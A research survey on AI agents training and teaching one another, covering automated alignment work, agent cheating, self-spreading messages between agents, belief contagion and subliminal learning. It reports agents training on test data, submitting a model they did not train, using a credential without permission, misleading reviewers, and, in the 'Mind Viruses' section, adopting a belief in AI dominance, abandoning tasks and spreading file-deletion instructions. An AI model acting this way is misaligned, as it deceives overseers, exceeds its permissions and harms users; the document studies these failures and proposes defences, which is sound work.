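Agents can also train a model to behave better. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce safety failures such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) followed in August with a broader test, in which agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misaligned behaviour.

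For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code. The agent then trained the student for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it. All five agents could see the results and copy one another's code. The rules banned training the student on outputs from the agent or any stronger model, so the agents could not just pass on their own good behaviour. In 74% of the methods, the training data included text the student had written.

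Chen and colleagues measured success by the share of the gap to a perfect score that training closed:

gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers tested each failure on three to five benchmarks and combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its combined score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easy benchmarks.

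| Failure | Student | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: exploiting a flawed measure of the goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception: stating what it knows to be false under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection: obeying instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks: helping with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias: letting a demographic group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
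| Privacy violation: misusing personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking: taking harmful actions for advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination: making claims its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty: sounding sure when it isn't | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy: giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the student's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original student. In almost all cases, they reduced the failures in Petri, a tool in which another model invents conversations meant to provoke them.

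Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The researchers' 30 proposals covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pull ahead. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but the 85% is an average of the best method from each run, while the 20% is an average of all the human proposals. Anthropic says the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal.

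The comparison still gives the agents an advantage. They could test and revise their ideas, and each run's winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck raised its score. The researchers submitted one idea and never saw a result. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the paper with a more cautious title, describes the human methods as "one-shot". In another 30 runs, agents started from the researchers' ideas and did about as well as those that chose their own.

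The repairs had side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced the student's score in general knowledge, word problems or following instructions, but the score for following instructions still fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A drop in all ten is unlikely to be chance. They missed this because they rejected a model only if the 95% confidence intervals before and after training didn't overlap. With 200 prompts and a score near 60%, each interval extends nearly seven points either way, so a model could lose 13 points and still pass. Comparing each model before and after training, prompt by prompt, would probably have caught some of these losses.

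In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. It tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This suggests that a weaker tutor can improve a stronger student's behaviour. But the agent had used Petri to choose its data, so Petri was no longer an independent test, and it covered only the ten failures.

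Chen and colleagues add that they didn't check whether the repairs survive further reinforcement learning, and that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related danger in research that is hard to check. People and agents may both miss a systematic error and become confident in a model that is still misaligned.

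### How agents broke the rules

PostTrainBench prohibited agents from training on test questions, changing the test program, or submitting a model they hadn't trained from the given base model. Another AI agent read the code from each run to check for violations. If it found one involving test data or another model, the run received the base model's score.

In one large group of runs, the judge flagged 23 cases of training on test data, from five agents. Some agents loaded the test questions directly, while others presented them as new examples or used public data that already contained them. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent, accounted for 12 of the cases in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents find more of these shortcuts. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on the benchmark and had no violations, so ability can't be the whole explanation. Some violations may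 also have been mistakes, because the part of the function-calling data labelled "train" contains the test, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice this.

Another agent, Kimi K2.5, submitted the official Qwen model after its own training attempts failed. It wrote this in a code comment, and Rank and colleagues found the substitution.

One agent also used a credential without permission. The test program needed a key to a paid OpenAI service to grade some answers, and the rules allowed no other use of it. About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted this rule. Around hour seven, after several failed attempts, it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the rule was no longer in the text the agent could read. The judge's instructions don't mention the key, so an agent could break this rule and still pass.

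Newer agents still have this problem. Lim and colleagues used Opus 4.6 for their experiments partly because newer Claude models either gave very uneven results or trained on test data in early trials.

Chen and colleagues checked the code before each training run and had a second monitor read the full records afterwards. This monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In 10, it had imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in 8 it had tried to mislead the reviewer, with some attempts falling into more than one group. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agent and the monitor were the same model, so they may miss the same problems, and Anthropic notes that it helped the monitor that agents still wrote about their cheating in their reasoning.

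### Why a single target score causes trouble

PostTrainBench asked agents to maximize the student's score on one named benchmark. An agent can raise that score by making the student better at the skill or by teaching it the test answers, and the second can be much easier. The score alone doesn't show which happened.

An agent can also inflate the score without breaking any explicit rule. Suppose that testing the same model repeatedly gives scores with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the best of ten scores will be about three points above the true value. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' experiment noticed this effect and retested 23 of their best models. For 19 of them, the first score had been higher than the average of the later ones.

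Using several benchmarks helps, especially if they measure the skill in different ways. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. A hidden test is a further safeguard, as long as the agent receives no scores from it. Otherwise the agent could use those scores to choose between models, and so optimise for that test too.

### What a job specification should contain

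A job specification should tell the agent what the score is for and which ways of raising it are acceptable. Here is an invented example for a developer who wants a small model to answer chemistry questions.

| Item | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer new first-year chemistry questions correctly. The test scores are only an estimate of this. |
| Student | Start from the supplied weights and submit only a model trained from them. |
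| Data | Use the listed public sources and the student's own answers. Ask before using another model's output. |
| Access | Use only the training machine and the accounts provided for this job. |
| Budget | Use at most 40 GPU-hours and 20 full tests. Time a short trial before each long run. |
| Other skills | Lose no more than three points in mathematics or following instructions. |
| Halfway review | Stop after 20 GPU-hours, propose a different strategy and wait for a decision. |
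| Failure | If training doesn't work, return the original model and explain what went wrong. |
| Records | Keep the data, code, starting weights and every score, including repeated tests. |

The instruction about failure gives the agent an acceptable way to finish without a good result. PostTrainBench told agents never to ask the user for feedback and to submit a fine-tuned model, so Kimi K2.5 had no permitted way to report that its training had failed. The halfway review is included because Lim and colleagues found that agents rarely reconsider their strategy unless a person tells them to.

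Enforcing the limit on losses in other skills requires enough test questions to detect a loss. If training changes the result on 15% of questions, the difference in score between the original and fine-tuned models has a standard error of about one point on a 1,500-question test, so a three-point drop would usually be detectable. With 200 questions, the standard error would be 2.7 points.

Software should enforce as many of these rules as possible, because an agent may forget or ignore a written one. The scoring program can run on another machine, which keeps its key and the hidden questions out of the agent's reach. The system can remove known test questions from all incoming data, count the tests and stop the job when the budget runs out. It can also trace the submitted weights back to the original student. This leaves a judge mainly with checks that require understanding the code, such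 as whether "new" training examples are disguised test questions. The developer still needs to run separate acceptance tests before using the model.

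## Sharing notes, skills and messages, and the errors that travel with them

The four agents in Zhou and colleagues' experiment trained a student and also taught one another. They read their teammates' files and copied useful methods within hours, although their own weights never changed. Any agent that can read text and save files can learn from a peer this way. It may copy a skill file (a written procedure for some kind of task), read notes in a shared memory, or save what seems useful from a message.

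The lesson lasts only if the agent writes it to a file, because the message disappears with the rest of the prompt. The agent can read the file again before its next task. Some systems also load certain files into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads first. Suppose the physics model from the first section had written in a shared file that every way a molecule moves contributes equally to its heat capacity. Other agents would then start from this mistake and might copy it into their own notes, where it would remain even if someone deleted the original.

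### Searching alone or copying a peer

An agent can copy a discovery instead of making it, but some agent has to make it first. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, studied this trade-off with agents that each pursued their own reward. In their first experiment, ten copies of a language model chose among 25 options for 100 rounds. Each option had a fixed average reward, but individual rewards varied, so one try was weak evidence of an option's value. Before choosing, an agent could look at one peer's choice from the previous round and the reward that peer had received. The agent had 4,096 tokens per round for all its thinking, including deciding whether to watch a peer and which one. It couldn't save unused tokens, and if it ran out before choosing, it received no reward.

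To check that watching peers could help at all, Jha and colleagues first ran the task with a simple algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound). In its usual form, for payoffs between 0 and 1, UCB gives each option the score

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of choices made so far and n is how often the agent has tried this option. It then picks the option with the highest score. After 20 choices, an option that has paid 0.6 on average over ten tries scores 1.37, while one that has paid 0.5 over two tries scores 2.23. UCB therefore tries the second option again, because it knows less about it. In the social version, the algorithm first uses the same kind of rule to decide whether to learn from a peer, and from which one, and then chooses an option. These agents earned about 0.26 more per round than agents using UCB alone, mainly because they found good options sooner.

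The language models differed in how they used their peers. The table shows how each model's results changed when its agents could watch one another instead of working alone.

| Model | Total reward | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −52% |

Jha and colleagues had only eight runs per model, and after they corrected for multiple comparisons, the drop in reward per token was statistically significant only for GPT-OSS. Qwen and Ministral received about as much reward as before but used more tokens.

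These results arose because the agents stopped looking for options after copying one, so the group as a whole tried far fewer. GPT-OSS agents usually copied good options. In 93% of the cases that allowed a comparison, the option an agent copied had a higher average payoff than the best one it had found on its own. Deliberating about peers also used up tokens. Qwen agents completed a choice in 98% of rounds when they worked alone but in only 81% when they could watch others.

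Copying can help individual agents while limiting what the group finds. Suppose ten agents each try one of 25 options at random, then all switch to the most successful option they found and stop searching. Nearly every agent does better by switching, but the chance that any of them has tried the best option is only 34%. If each agent had tried five different options at random before copying, the chance would have been 89%.

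Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems. Reserving half the tokens for the choice raised Qwen's completion rate by about 20 points. In a separate test, they blocked watching in 15% of cases and made the agent pick an option it had neither tried nor seen, which led GPT-OSS groups to select slightly more options. Neither change gave the social agents a reliable lead over solo agents under the same rule. The models probably also struggle to weigh a peer's findings against their own.

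### Copying skill files and improving them

In the choice task, an agent could copy an option but not improve it. Agents can both copy and improve skill files, so one agent's discovery can become the starting point for another's. In their second experiment, Jha and colleagues gave groups of five agents the IFBench benchmark, in which each answer has to satisfy several constraints that a program can check. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise one of its skill files, test one again, copy the file that a peer had just used, or leave its files unchanged. It then chose a file to use on a task. Revising took a lot of computation because the system tested every new version on 100 training examples.

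Jha and colleagues ran six groups in each condition for each of two models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash. They scored the files on 200 new examples and compared social groups with solo agents that had spent the same total number of tokens on learning. An agent that copies a skill from a peer only has to read and use it, because the peer has already done the search.

At equal cost, access to peers raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points for GPT-OSS and 1.0 for GLM, and neither gain was distinguishable from chance. GLM's accuracy averaged 1.3 points higher with peers during learning, but the solo agents had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS agents with peers copied files in 36% of rounds, compared with 8% for GLM, and used a third fewer learning tokens than solo GPT-OSS agents for about the same accuracy. Part of that saving comes from the experiment's design, which lets copied files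 skip the 100-example test.

The agents did build on one another's work. By the last round, 83% of the GPT-OSS files and 57% of the GLM files had been revised by one agent, copied by another, and then revised again. But the five files in a GPT-OSS group typically all descended from a single early revision, while five solo agents ended with almost five separate lines of descent. GLM groups kept 2.3 lines on average. If all of a group's files descend from one revision that contains a bad habit, the whole group may inherit it. The agents' later agreement would then be poor evidence that the habit is sound, for the same reason that agreement among copies of a model is poor evidence.

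Agents did better when they let peers make progress before copying them. In another test, each agent had to look at a peer exactly four times. GLM agents that spread these looks over the whole run finished 2.4 points above those that used all four in the first ten rounds, and 3.0 points above solo agents, though the second difference is less certain. The effect for GPT-OSS was similar but not statistically significant. Early on, a fifth of the copied files were still the unmodified version that every agent had started with.

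A fixed rule may also be enough to decide when to copy. Jha and colleagues compared agents that copied by such a rule with a solo system in which software, not the language model, managed the skill files. The copying agents used 76% to 78% fewer learning tokens, and their final accuracy was within about one point of the solo system's. Choosing the peer at random worked about as well as choosing it with UCB, perhaps because copying had left the peers with nearly identical scores. These results come from one benchmark. All the agents in a group also used the same model and training examples, and agents with different experience would have more to offer one another.

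### What agents share on Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, have different owners, models and jobs. Chen and colleagues, whose study the first section introduced, collected 68,228 posts from 12 days in early 2026 and discarded 58% of them as automated spam. Posts about how to do something drew 181 comments on average, compared with 44 for posts about concepts, though a few very popular posts dominate such averages. The agents were also much more willing to teach than to ask. They wrote 11 posts without a question for every post with one, whereas the human forums used for comparison have more questions than statements.

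Two people classified 138 comments from five discussions. In 22%, the agent praised or confirmed the post, in 18% it extended the idea, and in 12% it talked about applying it, as when one agent announced that it was saving the advice to its notes. Another 8% asked a question and 19% were spam. The comments about applying advice come closest to evidence of learning, but they don't show that the agent saved anything or did any task better afterwards. Chen and colleagues also estimate that people steered 15% to 20% of the active posters to some degree, so the agents didn't produce all of this behaviour by themselves.

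A companion paper, *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026), draws on a month of daily observation of Moltbook and similar sites. Many agents had come to organise what they knew in the same way, with a long-term memory file, daily logs, notes on particular tools, and separate skill files that they could install, refine and pass on. Shared default settings may explain some of this similarity. The observers also saw security problems spread with the skills. One skill looked like a weather tool but stole credentials. Within 24 hours of an agent discovering this, others had built tools for checking skills.

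That is an encouraging example of peers correcting a danger, but it is only one case. One person coded the observations, the researchers themselves ran agents on the sites, and some of the posts may have come from people. The paper is more useful for suggesting what to test than for estimating how often agents learn from one another or how often a bad skill goes unnoticed.

### Goals that agents persuade one another to adopt

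A malicious skill reaches only the agents that install it, but an idea can spread further if every agent that accepts it also tries to pass it on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) use the title term for ideas or goals that spread through a group this way. They gave one agent a belief and an instruction to spread it, then searched automatically for wordings that spread well. Because these messages were designed to spread, the results don't show how often such ideas would arise by accident.

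In the first of two set-ups, six agents worked through a list of coding tasks in a shared workspace. One of them had the belief in its system prompt and could only send private messages. Each agent kept a memory file, which it could add to one last time at the end before losing its context. A judge model read these files and counted an agent as infected only if its notes clearly argued for the belief.

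Harmless beliefs, such as devotion to whale welfare, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The belief that AI systems should dominate people spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some Gemini agents that adopted it abandoned their coding tasks, wrote files meant to preserve the belief, and discussed how to deal with agents that had not joined them. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent commands to the cloud service it ran on. Few agents adopted the belief when the first agent to hold it could reach the rest only through one intermediary.

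The second set-up tested whether an idea could survive many such steps. An agent carrying the idea briefly exchanged messages with a new agent, and then both lost their context. If the new agent had saved the idea in its files, it went on to meet another new agent. This continued for up to ten steps. Each agent had a memory file and a file called SOUL.md, which describes its character and goals. The software loads SOUL.md into the agent's system prompt. Papadopoulos and colleagues took this arrangement from OpenClaw, the agent software on which Moltbook is built.

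Beliefs often changed as agents passed them on. A call for AI rights weakened into a general practice of treating other minds as real, and a claim about American dominance became a remark about the software the agents ran on. The altered versions sometimes spread as well as the originals, so a developer who searches the files for the original claim could miss most of the versions derived from it. Beliefs changed less when the message included an instruction to copy it word for word.

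Papadopoulos and colleagues also wrote four messages that asked for an action, from saving a small advertisement to deleting a user's files. All four spread among agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and among those using Gemini 3 Flash. Success depended heavily on where the infected agent had saved the message.

| Where the message was saved | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Failed to pass it on | Next agent didn't accept |
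|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

When the message was in another file, the agent usually overlooked or ignored it in its next session. Averaged over both groups, an infected agent passed the message on in about half of its meetings. If p is the chance of infection at each meeting, the message keeps spreading when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, which here is about two. This assumes that the others are just as susceptible and have not already seen the message.

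The models differ a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the message was already in its own SOUL.md, and it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its SOUL.md was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action messages as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although both had resisted the belief in AI dominance. Neither a model's general ability nor its resistance to one kind of message reliably predicts how it will respond to another kind.

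Spreading a message through public posts was much harder. In a local imitation of Moltbook, the same search found no message that could spread by persuasion alone. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and other posts competed for their attention. A version that used an installation script to overwrite SOUL.md had moderate success with Gemini 3 Flash, but the script replaced much of the persuasion. On the real Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to get such a message to spread, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

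### How a group comes to hold a belief

Agents can also adopt a claim just because enough peers accept it, with no instruction to spread anything. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how many peers this takes. They told a small Qwen model, with three billion weights, that k of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston, and asked it to answer "adopt" or "decline". From the scores a and d that the model assigned to these two words, they calculated

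probability of adopting = 1 / (1 + exp(d − a))

As the number of peers grew, the probability rose slowly, then steeply, and then levelled off. Banerjee and Moghaddas call the number of peers at which it reaches 50% the adoption threshold. For a plausible forecast, the threshold was 3 if the peers were experts and 9.4 if they were unreliable. Less plausible forecasts needed more peers, but the model accepted even implausible ones under enough pressure. The description of the agent in the system prompt had the largest effect. Agents described as credulous adopted the claim after a single peer had done so, and highly sceptical ones never did.

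Banerjee and Moghaddas then linked 30 such agents in a network, made a few of them believers, and let each of the others respond to its own neighbours. They compared random networks with clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours are mostly linked to one another. For claims near the tipping point, belief reached 67% of agents in clustered networks and 43% in random ones. An agent in a cluster is more likely to pass its threshold because it is more likely to hear the claim from several peers at once. So a team of agents that mostly talk among themselves may settle on a doubtful claim more readily than agents with scattered contacts.

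Banerjee and Moghaddas got a whole group to believe a claim by gradually adding agents that never gave it up. When they took this pressure away, the other agents still believed the claim. The gap between the pressure needed to establish a belief and the pressure needed to keep it was widest for the least plausible claims. The same pattern appeared with forecasts of commuting times and with Mistral 7B, except that Mistral showed no gap for plausible claims.

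Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that a consensus is far harder to remove than to establish. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they withdrew the original pressure but gave the agents no evidence against the forecast. Once every agent has accepted a claim, each one still sees that all its neighbours believe it, so it isn't surprising that removing the first believers changes nothing. Contrary evidence, such as a thermometer reading, might have worked better. The models were also small and had no way to check a forecast. A developer who removes a faulty agent from a group won't necessarily remove what the others learned from it.

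A group can settle on a preference that its members did not start with. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had pairs of agents choose one of two words and rewarded them when they chose the same one. Each agent remembered its last few meetings. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers first measured how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then used those probabilities to run the simulation. Groups of 24 agents sometimes strengthened an existing preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed one where there had been none. When choosing between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies.

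Group size also mattered. With one pair of words, GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word in 63% of runs with a small group and in every run with a very large one. Llama agents tested alone preferred one word of another pair, but groups of six or more moved towards the other. Choosing a word is very different from doing harm, but the result is a reason to test a system with as many agents as it will have in use.

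### Preferences passed on by evaluators

When one agent marks another's work, it may pass on its taste as well as its judgement of what is correct. Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, tried to measure this with three agents that all used the same DeepSeek model. Each agent could answer in five styles, such as working step by step or citing evidence. It wrote two answers in different styles and another agent picked the better one. The software then multiplied the winning style's weight by 1.08 and the losing style's by 0.96, so the agent used the winning style more often. After 20 rounds, Liu measured how far the weights had moved:

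influence = ‖weights after − weights before‖ / ‖weights before‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the list of weights, treated as a vector. The average influence was 0.20. But when Liu replaced the evaluators with coin flips, it was still 0.13, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Much of the movement may therefore be random drift with no preference behind it.

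Liu also reports that preferences die out along a chain of agents but grow into a "cascade" when all the agents mark one another's work. Neither finding is very informative. The chain figure is a product of several numbers below 1, so it would be small even with coin flips, and any positive influence between agents is enough to pass the threshold for a cascade. A committee of three evaluators reduced the measured influence by 69% compared with a single evaluator. However, the measure looks too noisy to show how much committees help, since in one run the committee's influence was 0.07, about half the coin-flip average.

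Biases may also pass between agents without appearing openly in what they write. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) cites *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that this can happen through prompts alone. If so, reading the messages would not be enough to detect these biases. A later section covers subliminal learning, a related effect that involves training data.

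### Warning agents and keeping them to their original behaviour

The simplest and most effective defence that Papadopoulos and colleagues tried was a short paragraph in SOUL.md that warned the agent about self-spreading ideas. With this warning, agents almost never accepted the action messages, and the automatic search failed to find new wordings that got past it. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to remove the message from their own SOUL.md files.

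Agents with an empty SOUL.md and nothing to do were the easiest to infect. Giving agents coding tasks lowered the infection rate, mostly because infected agents worked on their project files instead of passing the message on. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them more suspicious, but giving them a detailed personality did not protect them.

A warning of this kind works by describing a recognisable pattern, a message that contains an instruction to copy it. An ordinary error in a shared note comes with no such instruction, so the warning would probably be less effective against it. In the debates of Becker and colleagues, the false passages contained no requests, and a warning about unreliable information helped only some of the time. A developer should also check that warned agents still accept useful advice from their peers.

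Some changes in behaviour come from a whole conversation, so there is no single message to warn against. Chang and colleagues looked for these changes in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. Three agents talked and then chose whether to cooperate, for five rounds. In some games, all three had the same neutral instructions. In others, a neutral agent played against one told to value honesty and other people's well-being and one told to win by any means, including lies. Before and after each game, the neutral agent answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits, and its score for each trait was the share of its answers that matched that trait. The study included over 3,500 games across all conditions.

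The table shows the change in the neutral agent's score, in percentage points, averaged over four anti-social traits, such as the belief that the end justifies the means. The last two columns cover games with mixed opponents in which Chang and colleagues tried a remedy at every turn.

| Model | Neutral opponents | Mixed opponents | Instructions repeated | Instructions and traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
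| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +23 | +34 | −3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +11 | +35 | +42 | +10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −8 | −7 | +9 | −16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | +2 | +3 | +1 |

Much of DeepSeek's change came from the game itself, since it also appeared with neutral opponents. The difference between the first two columns is a better estimate of the other players' effect. It is 24 points for Llama, 9 for DeepSeek, and close to zero for the other two models.

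Repeating the system prompt made all four models' scores worse here. It was an obvious remedy to try, because models tend to give their instructions less weight as a conversation grows longer. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop to the instructions not mentioning the cooperative habits that the model already had. Repeating the neutral instructions may also simply remind the agent to compete, because they begin by telling it that it is a competitive game player.

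Their own remedy is steering with implicit traits. Before the game, the developer gives the agent the questionnaire and notes every trait for which at least 85% of its answers match. During the game, the developer repeats the system prompt and adds a random statement of one of those traits, such as that it is important to treat people kindly. This works without access to the model's weights. Scores moved in an anti-social direction much less than with the repeated prompt alone, and DeepSeek's no longer did so on average, though Llama's score still ended 10 points higher.

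The test favours this method, however, because the added statements come from the same questionnaires that measure the result. An agent that has just read that kindness is important will probably agree with similar statements, whether or not it treats the other players better. The agents' behaviour in the games would be stronger evidence. The method can also reinforce only traits the model already has, so it would not help a model that was uncooperative from the start, and it could strengthen a bad trait that scored above 85%.

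### Limiting who can write to shared memory

The results for SOUL.md suggest another defence, which is to make the files that go into an agent's system prompt read-only for agents. A message could then reach only an agent's other files, where it was much less likely to spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not include this defence among the seven variations they compared, so its effect is a prediction. It should slow a harmful message but not stop it, because agents that had saved the message elsewhere still infected 17% of those they met.

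A complete ban on writing would also prevent agents from sharing what they have learned. A developer can instead let each agent write freely in its own notes and propose changes to the shared notes. The rules below are an invented example for a team of chemistry agents.

| Text | Who can change it | Check before others use it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and SOUL.md | the developer | a person reads every change |
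| Shared skill files | a separate program, from agents' proposals | the new version must beat the old one on held-out questions |
| Shared facts | a separate program, from agents' proposals | the note must quote a source the agents can open |
| An agent's own notes | that agent | none, but other agents can't read them |
| Messages | any agent | the reader treats them as suggestions, not as instructions |

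The test on held-out questions would stop a skill that lowers accuracy, but not one that keeps accuracy up while doing something harmful in the background, like the weather tool that stole credentials. Skill files that contain code therefore need a security check and a sandbox to run in. The program that accepts proposals should not be an agent that decides by itself, because a persuasive message could then infect the one agent able to write to everyone's files.

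The developer can also use these rules to keep the search from narrowing. If the shared folder holds only the best skill file, all the agents will soon be revising the same one. The developer can keep the best file from each of several lines of revision with little overhead. Letting agents work alone for a while before they open the folder also gives them time to find something worth sharing.

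## Traits that pass between models through training data

When one model writes training data for another, the student can pick up a trait that no reader would find in the text. This effect is called subliminal learning. Because of it, reading the data gives developers much less protection than reading a shared skill file before any agent uses it. Subliminal learning is a risk for peer tutoring because many of the training methods in earlier sections let one model write, score or choose what another learns from.

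### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. They told a language model, the teacher, in its system prompt that it loved owls, then had it continue short lists of numbers. In an example from a later study, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the teacher receives five numbers, starting with 192, 437 and 362, and a request for up to ten more. It replies with 654, 823, 571 and so on. Cloud and colleagues filtered out every reply that contained anything but numbers in the requested format and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher but never saw the sentence about owls. When they asked for its favourite animal, it named owls over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for controls.

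Cloud and colleagues also trained students on numbers, code or step-by-step reasoning from a misaligned teacher, and the students became misaligned too, as Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) note in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. But the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different base.

Three members of the original team have since shown that more complicated traits can pass between models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions, with anything about letters or spelling filtered out. Training a student on these answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. The student reached 59.8% when only the attention layers were trained in both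 models.

In another experiment, the teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student trained only on numbers, yet it answered 23.5% of prompts with women's names in French and none of those with men's names. A third teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. Some of these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which contain more information than the numbers it wrote.

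### Why a shared starting point matters

The effect also appears in small image classifiers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a teacher network with outputs for the ten digits and some extra outputs that have no task. Training the teacher to recognise digits also changes its extra outputs, because all the outputs use the same inner layers. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher then learns to reproduce only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. It gains some ability to recognise digits, although its training data contains no digit images or labels.

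Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical argument for why this can happen. Let θ be the shared starting weights and θ + d the teacher's weights, where d is small. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights.

1. The teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by approximately Jd.
2. The student starts at θ and minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. One small step of gradient descent, with step size η, changes its weights by ηJᵀJd.
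3. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is their dot product, d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|², which is never negative.

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at right angles to it, but never away from it. Suppose d came from one small training step that made the teacher more likely to name owls. To a first approximation, the student's step can't make the student worse at that training task, even if the outputs it copies are all numbers.

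In an invented example, a model has two weights, and its only visible output is the first weight plus twice the second, so J = (1, 2). The teacher's change is d = (0.3, 0.1), which raises the output by 0.5. With η = 0.1, the student's first step is (0.05, 0.10), and its overlap with d is 0.025. If the first weight alone sets the preference for owls, the teacher gained 0.3 and the student gains 0.05 without training on anything about owls. But if another trait depends on the first weight minus the second, the teacher gained 0.2 of it and the student loses 0.05. This can happen because the theorem covers the overall direction of the teacher's change, not each trait separately. In experiments with language models, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can gain a different trait more strongly than the one its teacher had.

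The argument assumes the two models start from the same weights. If they don't, the student's outputs depend on its weights differently from the teacher's, and the overlap can be negative. The argument also assumes a small change in the teacher, a small step by the student, and plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. If the visible outputs don't reflect the teacher's change at all, Jd is zero and the student learns nothing. The owl teacher fits the argument only loosely, because its preference came from a prompt and its weights never changed, but Cloud and colleagues also got the same effect from fine-tuned teachers.

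The theorem's guarantee covers only the first step of a long training run. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that a larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but can leave less of that change recoverable over many steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tested digit classifiers with 100 random seeds and concluded that the student's updates stayed aligned with the teacher's trait and helped cause the transfer. Neither result explains why the effect in language models can be as large as it was for the owl preference.

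### What carries the trait

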